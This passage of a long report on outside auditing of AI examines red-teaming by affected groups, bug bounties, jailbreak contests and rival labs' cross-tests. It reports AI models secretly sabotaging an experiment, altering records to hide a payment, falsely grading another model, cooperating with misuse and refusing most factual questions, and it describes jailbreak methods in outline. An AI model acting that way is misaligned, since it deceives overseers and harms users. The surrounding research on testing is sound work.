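Two people then rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their reasons. If their ratings differed by two points or more, a third person read both explanations and added a rating. Raters normally belonged to the group a conversation was about, but the researchers also collected ratings from outsiders for comparison. In the table, the p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if group membership had no effect.

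| Measure | Members of the targeted group | Other people | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |
| Hate speech tests rated as violations | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Stereotype tests rated as violations | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |

Members of a group were no better at making the chatbot break the assigned rule, but they were more likely to see hate speech in what it wrote. (For both rules together, the paper's tables give 45% for members and 38% or 39% for outsiders, although its text gives 30% for outsiders.) Members more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders more often gave the chatbot credit for a disclaimer.

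This experiment is the best evidence on the question, and it gives stronger support to the idea that group members are better at recognizing failures than to the idea that they are better at finding them. But members' knowledge had little chance to help with the search, because the researchers told everyone which group to target and which rule to break. For example, an outsider might never have thought to test for prejudice against Hispanic women without being told to. The experiment also provides little evidence about motive, because the researchers paid people for their time, not for finding flaws, and gave members and outsiders the same assignment.

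There was no set of correct answers to check against, so a higher rate of flagging is not necessarily more accurate. Weidinger and colleagues argue that affected communities have the more legitimate say on what offends them. That seems right for offense, which depends partly on how the people concerned take a remark. It would not apply to a question such as whether a hiring program rejects more older applicants, because answering that requires counting rejections.

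The paper also gives some unexpected support to everyday auditing. It sorted conversations from STAR, two earlier red-team efforts and real users' complaints into 20 themes. Advice and recommendations accounted for about 30% of the complaints but under 1.5% of the conversations in each of the three red-team efforts. The complaints involved different systems, and a user may flag an answer that is merely useless, but organized testers evidently spent little time on a theme that often gave ordinary users trouble.

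### Tests of recent chatbots

Professional red teams still seem to draw on a narrow range of people. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), researchers interviewed 22 people who test language models, and none reported working with experts from outside computer science on this task. One of them described splitting a sentence into phrases and putting each in a different language, as many bilingual families do when they talk. This can get past safeguards that work in a single language.

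Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, asked people who had experienced a prejudice to test chatbots for it. The 20 participants were students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul. Many Koreans regard these universities as inferior and call them by a derogatory name, *jibangdae*. Each participant had 45 minutes to get a chatbot of their choice, usually ChatGPT, to produce prejudiced statements about people like them.

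The participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful. Many drew on their own lives. One private tutor had heard that parents in certain neighborhoods wanted only tutors from prestigious universities. He asked the chatbot to play such a parent phoning a friend after interviewing a *jibangdae* graduate. The chatbot added insults that he had not suggested, about the graduate's shabby looks and timid speech.

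Kim and colleagues studied finding flaws as well as rating them, but each participant rated the flaws they had found themselves. The STAR results suggest that outsiders might have counted fewer successes. Participants most often told the chatbot to play a prejudiced character, and a chatbot that does so may only be following instructions. Their 17 judgments that the chatbot had added prejudices of its own are stronger evidence of a flaw.

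Participants in Kim and colleagues' study thought that outsiders could not have asked such searching questions. The study included no outsiders, so it could not test this belief, and Kim and colleagues call for research that directly compares outsiders with people from affected groups. No such comparison appears to have been done on recent chatbots. A good study would tell testers only to look for harm, without naming an affected group, and have separate raters judge what they found. It could also pay some of the outsiders for each flaw they find, to see whether money makes up for the lack of a personal stake.

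### Real and assigned dissent

Psychologists have studied the related question of whether someone who truly disagrees is more useful to a group than someone playing the part. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth in which participants discussed a compensation case with people whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. Each participant favored a low payment and learned that two others agreed. In some groups, another person argued for a high payment. Participants believed either that this was the person's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, but the person's words were identical in both cases.

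Participants then listed their thoughts. Those who heard the devil's advocate mostly thought of more support for the view they already held, while those who heard the real dissenter considered other views. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says this is because a real opponent stimulates people's own thinking and nobody can properly argue with someone who is pretending.

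*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether it matters if participants know what a devil's advocate really thinks. It compared a real dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose opinion was unknown. Judged by the number and quality of solutions people produced, the real dissenter worked better than all three, including the devil's advocate who believed the assigned argument.

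For AI testing, these experiments are evidence about how an audience responds to criticism. They suggest that engineers may take a complaint more seriously from a user who came forward independently than from a tester the company assigned to complain, even if both are sincere. The results can't show that a real opponent searches harder, because the researchers in the compensation case supplied the arguments. The dissenters also had an opinion but nothing to gain.

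### Speaking for a group

One tester cannot speak for everyone in a group. Kim and colleagues' participants had all encountered the same prejudice, but when asked how much it bothered them, they gave answers ranging from "not uncomfortable at all" to "very uncomfortable." In STAR, one rater considered a chatbot's remark that most Hispanics identify as Roman Catholic to be true and therefore acceptable, but other people might call it a stereotype. If a company recruits three members of a group and none of them objects, it still knows little about how other members would react.

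Whether a tester needs to represent her group depends on what she claims. If she shows that a photo app cuts out her wheelchair, she doesn't need other wheelchair users to back her, and anyone can repeat the test. But a company would have to ask many wheelchair users before saying that they generally find a caption degrading. Small subgroups need particular care. The chatbot tested in STAR was more likely to produce hateful or stereotyped output about some combinations of race and gender than the separate results for race and for gender would predict.

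### Distress and pay

Testing can hurt the people who do it. After 45 minutes of testing, participants in Kim and colleagues' study reported much more distress than before (a standardized effect of 1.08, considered large) and thought less well of their own group, though their individual self-esteem did not change measurably. The researchers found the reactions of five of the 20 participants worrying enough to recommend follow-up support. Several participants took the chatbot's insults as what society secretly thinks. Even a participant whose attacks all failed felt ashamed of having used his own experiences to try to get the chatbot to call him inferior.

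The study had no control group, so it could not separate the effect of seeing one's own group insulted from the effect of reading insults in general. Most participants were glad to have taken part, and 14 wanted more time. Each participant received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, or roughly $15 to $19 an hour. Twitter's contest paid only its five winners.

Some remedies are easy to adopt. Kim and colleagues let testers stop at any point and still receive full pay. They also suggest treating a good answer from the chatbot as an achievement too, so that testers are not hoping to be insulted. Screening is harder to get right. The researchers turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, which was surely correct, but such screening may also exclude some of the people who know the harm best.

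### Who recruits the testers

A company that recruits and pays affected people may turn them back into cooperative auditors. In *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms*, a report for the Algorithmic Justice League, Kenway, François and colleagues found that bounty platforms tend to favor the companies whose systems are being tested, and that these companies can usually block a finding from being published. The practitioners Deng and colleagues interviewed also described profit motives that worked against protecting marginalized groups, and worries about bad publicity.

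A tester's interest in the result does not depend on pay or on the access a company grants. A wheelchair user on Twitter's payroll would still want to appear in her own photos. But paying testers gives the company control over the tests. In STAR, the researchers chose the rule, the target and the level of aggression, whereas the people who tested Twitter's cropping in 2020 followed their own suspicions and published the results at once.

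The company can also end the arrangement. Twitter's contest needed approval from the company's executives and covered software that Twitter had already begun to retire. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the team behind the contest, hoped to make it permanent. In November 2022, after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company cut that team.

An outside body could recruit the testers instead. A disability organization, for example, might choose the testers and the tests, then publish the findings after giving the developer time to respond. The money could come from a common fund like the one that paid Gujarat's pollution auditors. Kenway and colleagues want stronger legal protection for such independent work. The developer would still have to grant access if the testers needed more than ordinary users have.

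## What bug bounties show about outside searchers

Software companies have paid outsiders to report security flaws since the 1990s, and the records are large enough to compare what outsiders find with what the companies' own staff find. However, most bounty hunters have not suffered from the flaws they report, and they stand to gain money, a reputation or a job. Bounties can therefore show how rewards affect a search and what a large, varied crowd adds, but not whether people search harder when a system has hurt them.

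### From report to repair

A company starts by publishing a scope, which lists the products people may test, the kinds of flaw it will pay for and the methods it forbids. A hunter who finds a flaw sends a report, ideally with steps to reproduce it. The company's engineers then decide whether the flaw is real, how serious it is, and whether they already knew about it. If it is real and new, the company pays the hunter, usually according to a published table, and sends the report to the team that can fix the flaw.

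A company rarely pays bounty hunters for a flaw that someone else has already reported, even if the flaw is still unfixed (Wachs, 2022, *Making Markets for Information Security*). Two people can therefore do the same work in the same week and only one gets paid. The company also judges the reports it has to pay for, so it can undervalue or ignore a flaw. Platforms such as HackerOne reduce this problem by publishing companies' response times and payouts, and by moderating disputes.

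Publishing flaws has caused friction since bug bounties began. The browser company Netscape coined the term "bug bounty" in 1995, after outsiders had embarrassed it by publishing flaws in its browser, and it paid only for flaws that stayed secret. Hunters often want their reports published as proof of skill. In a 2019 HackerOne survey with a non-representative sample, about 40% said they took part to learn and build a career, and only 14% said they did it for the money. Yet Wachs notes that only about a fifth of the flaws HackerOne handles appear on its public lists.

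### Inside and outside finds in two browsers

The most detailed comparison of insiders and outsiders concerns web browsers. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) covers 25,358 valid security reports on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome, and 6,066 on Firefox. The records run to September 2022 and span 14 years for Chromium and more than ten for Firefox. Outsiders submitted 48% of the Chromium reports and 30% of the Firefox ones. Nobody recorded how many hours either group spent, so these shares can't show which group searches better. But insiders and outsiders had more equal access than in most disputes over AI, since anyone can read either browser's source code.

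Insiders and outsiders reported different kinds of flaw. In Chromium, insiders most often found code that could read or write beyond the memory set aside for it, while outsiders most often found code that used memory the program had already released. In Firefox, both groups most often reported the first kind of error, but outsiders found flaws most often in the code that handles the structure of web pages, and insiders in the JavaScript compiler. For both browsers, the groups' reports also differed significantly in severity, programming language and the browser version affected.

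The most informative comparison Atefi and colleagues made is between flaws in stable releases, which the general public uses, and flaws in development releases, whose users are mostly testers. They also identified 55 flaws that attackers had exploited.

| Share of flaws affecting stable releases | Insiders' reports | Outsiders' reports | Flaws that attackers exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 50% | 79% | 100% |
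| Firefox | 46% | 58% | 89% |

Outsiders' reports resemble the flaws attackers exploit more closely than insiders' reports do. Insiders seem to remove many flaws in development releases, before attackers have much chance to use them, and outsiders find more of the flaws that reach the public. The difference therefore doesn't mean that insiders were looking in the wrong place. Outsiders still did not match the attackers closely. In Firefox, 62.5% of exploited flaws had the highest severity rating, compared with about 26% of outsiders' reports, though the first figure is rough because there were only 18 exploited Firefox flaws.

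Insiders might eventually have found the flaws that outsiders reported, even though the two groups found different mixes of flaws. Rediscovery rates give a hint of how likely that is. In stable releases, a second person independently reported about 9% of flaws in each browser. Rediscoveries were most common in the first few days after a report and then slowly declined, which suggests that a few flaws are easy enough for several people to find at about the same time, while many more can stay hidden for a long time. But the 9% includes second reports from both insiders and outsiders, and it would be higher if developers didn't fix flaws, because a fixed flaw can't be rediscovered.

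### Estimating what everyone missed

As with two audit teams, a company can use the overlap between the groups' finds to estimate how many flaws exist. Suppose insiders find 40 flaws, outsiders find 30, and 10 of these are the same. The insiders have found a third of the outsiders' flaws. If they have also found a third of all the flaws that exist, the total is

40 × 30 / 10 = 120.

Between them, the groups have found 40 + 30 − 10 = 60 different flaws, so another 60 remain unseen.

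Such an estimate is too low when both groups find the same easy flaws, and too high when they look in different places. The table shows a program with 100 flaws, half in the code that draws pages and half in the code that runs scripts. Insiders search mostly the drawing code and outsiders mostly the script code, and within each part the two groups search independently.

| | Drawing code | Script code | Whole program |
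|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws that exist | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Found by insiders | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Found by outsiders | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Found by both | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Estimate from the overlap | 50 | 50 | 120 |

The estimate is correct for each part but too high for the whole, because the groups mostly search different code and so share few finds. In the formula, a smaller overlap produces a higher estimate of the flaws that remain. Here it gives 60 unseen flaws when there are 40. If the groups had shared only one flaw, the estimated total would have been 1,200.

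Repairs push the estimate up too. If insiders fix a flaw within days, outsiders never get a chance to find it, and the overlap shrinks. In the browsers, developers fixed about a fifth of flaws within five days of the first report. Real data probably contain all these errors at once, so overlap estimates from ordinary bounty records deserve little trust. A company could get a better estimate by giving both groups the same frozen version for the same few weeks and estimating each part of the program separately. Even then, the estimate would leave out any part that neither group examined.

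### What higher rewards bought

In July 2024, Google raised the top reward in its main bounty program from $31,337 to $101,010. The increase was largest for flaws in its most sensitive products, and rewards for flaws in the least sensitive ones stayed the same. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by people affiliated with Google, compares the 18 months before the change with the six months after it.

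| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws per month | 35.4 | 48.3 |
| Average payment per flaw | $1,507 | $4,175 |
| Flaws per month from reports of exceptional quality | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| Average payment for these | $5,064 | $13,017 |
| Share of flaws in the most sensitive products | About 1% | About 7% |

Average pay rose by 177% and the number of flaws by 37%, so each 1% of extra pay went with about 0.2% more flaws. For the exceptional reports, the increase was about 1.3% for each 1% of extra pay, with a wide margin of error (0.4 to 5.4). On these averages, Google was spending roughly $148,000 more a month for 13 more flaws, or over $11,000 each. This is less expensive than it looks, because the mix had also improved.

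The rise in the total may have had other causes, since Wang and colleagues' tests for a jump at the time of the change were inconclusive. The evidence is better for flaws in the most sensitive products. There was a clear jump in those, while two Google programs that had not changed their rewards showed no significant change in the number of flaws. Still, six months is a short period, and the number of undiscovered flaws may also have changed.

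Much of the improvement came from people who had taken part before and now aimed at more valuable targets. The number of newcomers stayed about the same, but a small group of them found far more than earlier newcomers had. Wang and colleagues suggest that some hunters are professionals drawn by higher rewards, while others come across a flaw while using a product. The second group will report a flaw if the reward covers their trouble, but paying them more has little further effect. Affected parties who stumble on a flaw are probably more like this second group, so an easy way to report might do more than a six-figure prize to get them to come forward.

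Wang and colleagues call it a major open question whether the high-value flaws differ from those Google's own engineers and tools would have found anyway. The browser study can't settle this because it compares what each group reported, which doesn't show what insiders would have reported without the outsiders. Google could find out by withholding a random sample of outside reports from its internal teams for a few weeks, but only for minor flaws, since it would have to leave them unfixed during that time. Planting flaws in a test copy would avoid the risk of leaving real ones unfixed.

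### Why new searchers matter

A bounty program can find more flaws by getting more work out of the same hunters or by bringing in new ones. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied the rewards paid by 35 public programs on HackerOne. The number of flaws found in a program rose in proportion to the number of hunters to the power of 1.10, so a program with twice as many hunters had about 2.1 times as many finds. This could be partly because programs with many easy flaws attract more hunters.

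In a single bug bounty program, a hunter's chance of reaching a *k*th find was proportional to *k*^−1.85, and the hunter's total reward by that point was proportional to *k*^1.40. The expected payoff is the product of the two, so it was proportional to *k*^−0.45 and at the 20th find was about 73% of what it was at the 10th. Across all programs together, the expected payoff rose slowly, in proportion to *k*^0.19. Hunters therefore do better by moving to another program, and many did so when a new one opened. On average, finds in a program declined with its age *t* in proportion to *t*^−0.4, so a program with eight finds in its first week would have about two in its 32nd.

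Maillart and colleagues attribute this to each hunter's particular skills and habits, which lead the hunter to some flaws that others would miss. Once those run out, further effort finds little. They advise companies to spend money on recruiting newcomers rather than on keeping their best performers. That advice seems too strong, since veterans supplied much of the increase in valuable finds at Google. Wachs, whose data cover over 14,000 hunters and run to 2021, also found that hunters concentrated more on particular companies over time, presumably because knowing a system well is an advantage.

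The advice may still hold for AI audits, where the same few organizations repeatedly examine the same few companies. An auditor who returns every year knows the system better but brings the same habits. Adding a new examiner could be more useful than extending the old one's contract, if the new one gets comparable access.

### Bounties on AI safeguards

AI companies run ordinary security bounties as well as contests aimed at their models. OpenAI's security bounty rewarded reports of 409 flaws between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The contests mostly concern jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to answer requests its safeguards should block. A "universal" jailbreak is a single approach that works on a whole list of forbidden questions.

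Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) has the fullest results. The company tested filters meant to stop its Claude models from helping people make mass-casualty weapons, first with a prototype in a private program and then with a version open to the public for a week in February 2025.

| | Private program | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Active participants | 183 | 339 |
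| Estimated hours | More than 3,000 | About 3,700 |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Top prize offered | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Participants or teams who got answers to every question | None | 4 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | 1, plus a borderline case |

The public crowd may have succeeded for reasons other than its greater size and variety. It had fewer questions to get through and an automatic grader that told participants at once whether an answer counted. Anthropic had also revised the filters since the prototype, which had refused too many harmless requests. Chance alone could also explain the difference. If each of the 183 participants in the private program had had a 1 in 339 chance of finding a universal jailbreak, all of them would have failed 58% of the time.

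Reasonable confidence based on a clean private test can therefore be misplaced. Private testers found no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours, but the public found one in a related system within six or seven days. Anthropic noted that in real use it could watch for repeated attempts and update its filters, which it chose not to do during the challenge.

HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* confirms that Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes. That comes to about $15 per hour of work, but four winners received all of it and the other 335 participants got nothing. Contests like this buy a lot of searching for little money, but they favor people who can afford to work for nothing, which many affected parties cannot.

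Later contests offered larger rewards. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated system on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered the same amount for one prompt that got answers to ten questions on biological and chemical dangers, and its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered it for one that got answers to five biology questions. Neither company appears to have published how many people took part or whether anyone won, so the contests add nothing to the evidence on how well outsiders search.

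OpenAI had good reason to choose the participants in its biology contests from people who applied, because a successful entrant ends up with dangerous information and a way to get more. But Maillart and colleagues point out that selecting participants also leaves fewer of them and reduces the variety that makes a crowd useful. The sponsor also sets the questions in all these contests, so a hunter who noticed that the model gave worse medical advice to older people could not submit that finding.

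### Flaws that vendors will not pay for

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examines the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products to see which flaws they want reported. Of these companies, 40% ran a bounty, 16% accepted reports under a formal policy without paying, 8% gave only a contact address, and 36% had no public way to report a flaw. Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws specifically, and they were more likely to offer some form of safe harbor. The table shows how often policies listed certain flaws as accepted or excluded.

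| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the model itself (model extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Hostile instructions that take control of the model (prompt injection) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| False statements by the model (hallucination) | 1 | 6 |

Companies accept a flaw most readily when it resembles a traditional break-in or threatens their own property. In explaining why they excluded other flaws, eight companies said they wanted proof of a security impact, seven said the behavior was normal for a language model, and five said bug hunters could not reproduce it reliably. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and preventing all of them may be impossible.

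Some of these exclusions are sensible, because a bounty works best when an engineer can confirm and fix a flaw and the company can pay for it once. A model's general tendency to make things up can't be handled that way, and paying for each false statement would be too expensive. But the excluded flaws are often the ones that affected parties notice. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 publicly reported incidents involving the same companies. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of companies accepted reports of such problems. The incident database relies heavily on news stories, so it probably exaggerates the share of such incidents. Companies may also act on reports of flaws that their policies don't mention.

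In March 2026, OpenAI announced a bounty for abuse and safety risks that are not security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* reports that the program excludes general jailbreaks, but that flaws outside its listed categories may qualify if they offer a direct path to user harm and there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps." That condition would rule out many biases. For example, a hiring model that scores older applicants slightly lower across thousands of cases causes harm, but there may be no single flaw to repair. Twitter's bias bounty, by contrast, paid people for finding patterns like this.

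### Machine-written reports

A bounty also gives people a reason to send reports that are probably worthless. Suppose an AI model can write a plausible report for $1, and 1% of such reports earn $500. The sender expects to gain $4 on each one. If an engineer needs an hour to check each report, the company spends an average of 100 hours for every real flaw.

This happened to curl, a widely used free program for transferring data, which a small team maintains. During 2025, poor AI-written reports flooded its bounty program. According to the Linux news site LWN, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, tried three measures. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. He also shamed them publicly, which helped somewhat. On February 1, 2026, the team stopped paying for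 reports. Within two weeks fewer were arriving, though Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, thought it too early to draw conclusions.

By April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and most were good. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) put the share that identified real vulnerabilities at 15% to 16%, at least as high as in 2024, before the flood. Almost every reporter now seemed to be using AI. Developers of other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend.

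Curl's reports may have improved because the payments ended, leaving people who sent junk in the hope of money with no reason to continue. But AI models were also improving quickly over the same months, and good reports were rising at many projects, so curl's experience is not enough to separate the two causes. It does show that a well-known project can attract a great deal of competent searching without paying for it. In September, a researcher at Anthropic used the company's own scanning tool to find and report one of the worst flaws in curl for a long time, although curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* rules out any reward.

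Good reports take time to check too. In May, Stenberg described getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, in a post that Willison (2026) quotes. At one a day with 15% confirmed, the team would confirm about 55 vulnerabilities a year and have to read some 310 other reports, some of which describe ordinary bugs. In July, the team refused all vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while and expected a backlog when reporting resumed, but no backlog came. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*, recorded seven reports in the first week, one of them a confirmed flaw of low severity.

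The relief was brief, and by autumn Stenberg was again describing an avalanche. Many of the new reports described real flaws that arose only in what he called "crazy combos," sequences of options that an AI model had invented and that no real application was likely to use, so fixing them protected nobody. Reports from people whom a flaw has already harmed avoid this problem, because the harm shows that the flaw occurs in practice. Requiring bounty hunters to show whom a flaw could plausibly harm would filter out some of the contrived ones, but it could also reject a dangerous flaw that no attacker has yet thought of using.

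Since October 26, 2026, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. More than 90% of recent submissions are not severe enough to be kept private. Attackers can also read the public reports, and Stenberg accepts that this gives them slightly longer to exploit minor flaws before users get the fix.

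## Rival laboratories as challengers

Another AI company could search a model for faults more thoroughly than almost any bounty hunter. A leading laboratory has the computing power to run huge numbers of tests, researchers who train similar models, and private tests designed to catch faults in its own products.

A rival laboratory can win customers when a competitor's model looks unsafe, and its researchers can build their reputations by finding flaws that others missed. It may also want the whole industry to be safe, since a disaster involving one company's model could lead to public anger and new laws that affect them all. But a flaw does not hurt a rival as it hurts an affected party. If a competitor's hiring program turns away older applicants, the rival loses nothing, and it gains only if employers care enough to switch. Rivals therefore have the most reason to look for flaws that big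 customers notice, and little reason to expose weaknesses that their own models share.

### The 2025 exchange

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models, and in August they published the results together. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the public API, the interface outside programs use to query a model. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests.

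The table gives the main results. The first column is based on OpenAI's report, and the second on Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) and a summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

| | OpenAI's tests of Claude models | Anthropic's tests of OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Better results | Put the developer's instructions ahead of a user's conflicting ones slightly more reliably than o3 | o3 behaved better than Claude Opus 4 on most measures |
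| Worse results | Refused up to 70% of questions in tests of factual accuracy, and were often wrong when they answered | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more often with misuse, including requests about making drugs |

It is unclear how much of this was new to OpenAI. The company wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its own research priorities, and its list of lessons includes no flaw that it had missed. It did value Anthropic's less conventional scenarios, such as those about whistleblowing. The public probably learned more, because OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 that April without the safety report that usually accompanies a new model, although it later published some test scores.

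Both companies' reports include findings favorable to their rival. An automatic grader gave the Claude models lower marks than o3 for resisting one set of jailbreaks. OpenAI's staff read many of the transcripts, concluded that most of the gap came from the grader's mistakes, and said so. Anthropic published results that favored o3 over its own best model, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that Claude models did better at subtle sabotage, an unflattering result for Anthropic. The partisan students in Lind and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, passed on almost nothing unfavorable to their side.

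The candor may have come from the terms of the exchange. The companies had agreed to it in advance, and each knew that the other was about to publish a report on its models. The exchange therefore falls between a cooperative audit and an adversarial one. Because each company faced the other's criticism, both had reason to be fair, but also to be lenient.

The tests also had a technical bias. One of OpenAI's test sets consisted of conversations that its red team had developed by attacking OpenAI's own models. Claude did better than o3 on these, as one might expect, because nobody had adapted the attacks to Claude's weaknesses. A laboratory's existing tests are most likely to reveal flaws that its own models have had. To find flaws particular to a rival's model, the laboratory would have to spend time attacking that model.

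### The deal that lapsed

Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, called for more such tests after the exchange, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had come close to a second round. The financial news site 华尔街见闻 relayed in *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* that lawyers for both sides had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier that year. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and neither would have kept the other's data.

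*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the companies dropped the plan for unknown reasons and suggests several possible obstacles, including legal liability. If a company releases a model after a rival has warned it in writing, anyone who later sues can use the warning as evidence. Elon Musk, who has proposed a similar scheme, said the liability in such a case would be "enormous." That liability would make the warning effective, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to avoid receiving one.

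Even if the deal had gone through, it would have excluded the models that are most important to test before release. Rivals can test a commercial model only after the public has started using it.

### Testing without an invitation

A company can also test a competitor's public models without any exchange. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), working with Anthropic, tested models from six developers in simulated office and laboratory work. In one scenario, a model had objected to an experiment at an AI company and could secretly disable the experiment. In another, a founder asked for help that amounted to hiding a suspicious payment from investors. In a third, a model had to grade another model's refusal to obey an instruction, knowing that an honest grade would train future models not to refuse.

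| Behavior | Claude models | Other developers' models |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly sabotaged the experiment | None | Gemini 3.1 Pro in 11 of 20 runs, Kimi K2.6 in 1 of 20, the rest never |
| Altered company records to hide the payment | From 0 to 8 of 20 runs | From 0 of 20 (Gemini 3.5 Flash) to 20 of 20 (DeepSeek V4) |
| Gave a false grade | From 62% to 86% of 90 attempts | From 1% to 14% of 90 attempts |

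The results in the first two rows favor Anthropic, and those in the third do not. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking the models by any of these rates. They developed the sabotage scenario mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and chose grading cases involving values that Claude models tend to defend. Twenty runs is also a small sample. GPT-5.5 altered records in 13 of its 20 runs, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. Still, one run is enough to show that a model can do something, and anyone can read the published transcripts.

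Uninvited testing can also target a company's promises. Anthropic describes a project in its fellowship program that gave models from four companies more than 300,000 scenarios in which two principles conflicted. The researchers used the results to look for contradictions and ambiguities in OpenAI's model specification, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave.

Computer security has a longer record of this kind of work. Google's Project Zero, a team founded in 2014, looks for flaws in widely used software, including competitors' products, and normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. From 2019 to 2021 it reported 376 flaws under this deadline, including 96 to Microsoft, 85 to Apple and 60 to Google itself. The makers fixed about 93% of them. The deadline kept competitors from suppressing its reports, though Microsoft complained in 2015 when Google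 published a flaw two days before the planned fix.

Project Zero can usually work on its own copy of a program, but a laboratory testing a rival's hosted model needs an account, which the rival can close. In the month the 2025 results came out, Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools, alleging that OpenAI's programmers had broken its terms by using Claude while building new GPT models. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* notes the odd timing. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests, which it was free to refuse.

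### What patent challenges show

Patent law gives rivals a formal right to challenge each other's patents, and these challenges can be compared with the neutral examination that comes first. In the United States, an examiner spends an average of about 19 hours on an application and hears almost entirely from the applicant. Once the patent office grants the patent, a competitor can request *inter partes review*, which Congress created in 2011. The competitor submits earlier patents and publications to show that the invention was obvious or not new. If the challenge looks promising enough, a panel of the office's judges hears both sides and can cancel the patent's claims, the numbered statements that define what it covers.

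In the 2024 fiscal year, the office let about two-thirds of the petitions go forward, and in about 70% of their final decisions, the panels rejected every claim they considered. In Europe, anyone can oppose a patent within nine months of its grant. Over the long run, roughly a third of opposed patents are revoked entirely, a third are narrowed and a third survive unchanged.

These rates overstate how often examiners make mistakes, because challengers pick patents that look weak. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 patents are invalid. Competitors challenge 40 invalid patents and 16 valid ones, and the panel decides every case correctly. It cancels 40 of the 56 challenged patents, or 71%, although only 20% of all the patents were invalid.

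Researchers disagree about the size of this effect. Shawn Miller, who corrected for selection in American court cases, estimated in 2013 that about 28% of all patents would prove at least partly invalid for lack of novelty or for obviousness. Joachim Henkel and Hans Zischka, in *How Many Patents Are Truly Invalid?* (2019), argued that most German patents would lose at least some of their claims if challenged.

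The high cancellation rates also don't isolate the effect of a motive to find fault. A challenger may spend several hundred thousand dollars on one patent, far more than the cost of 19 hours of an examiner's time. Many challengers are also defending against a claim that they infringed the patent, so they are affected parties as well as rivals. An AI company facing no such threat might search less hard for faults.

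A company with a good case against a rival's patent may still do nothing, because cancelling the patent lets every competitor use the invention while the challenger alone bears the cost. Suppose a challenge costs $500,000 and success would be worth $300,000 to each of five companies. Together they would gain $1.5 million, but none would pay for the challenge alone. AI companies can face the same problem when exposing a flaw in one company's model would send its customers to several others.

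A formal right to challenge also depends on the body that hears the challenge. In 2025, the American patent office began turning away many more petitions for reasons unrelated to the patent's merits, such as a trial already scheduled in court. Unlike American law, European law generally lets challengers avoid retaliation by acting through a front person.

### Stolen secrets and exaggerated claims

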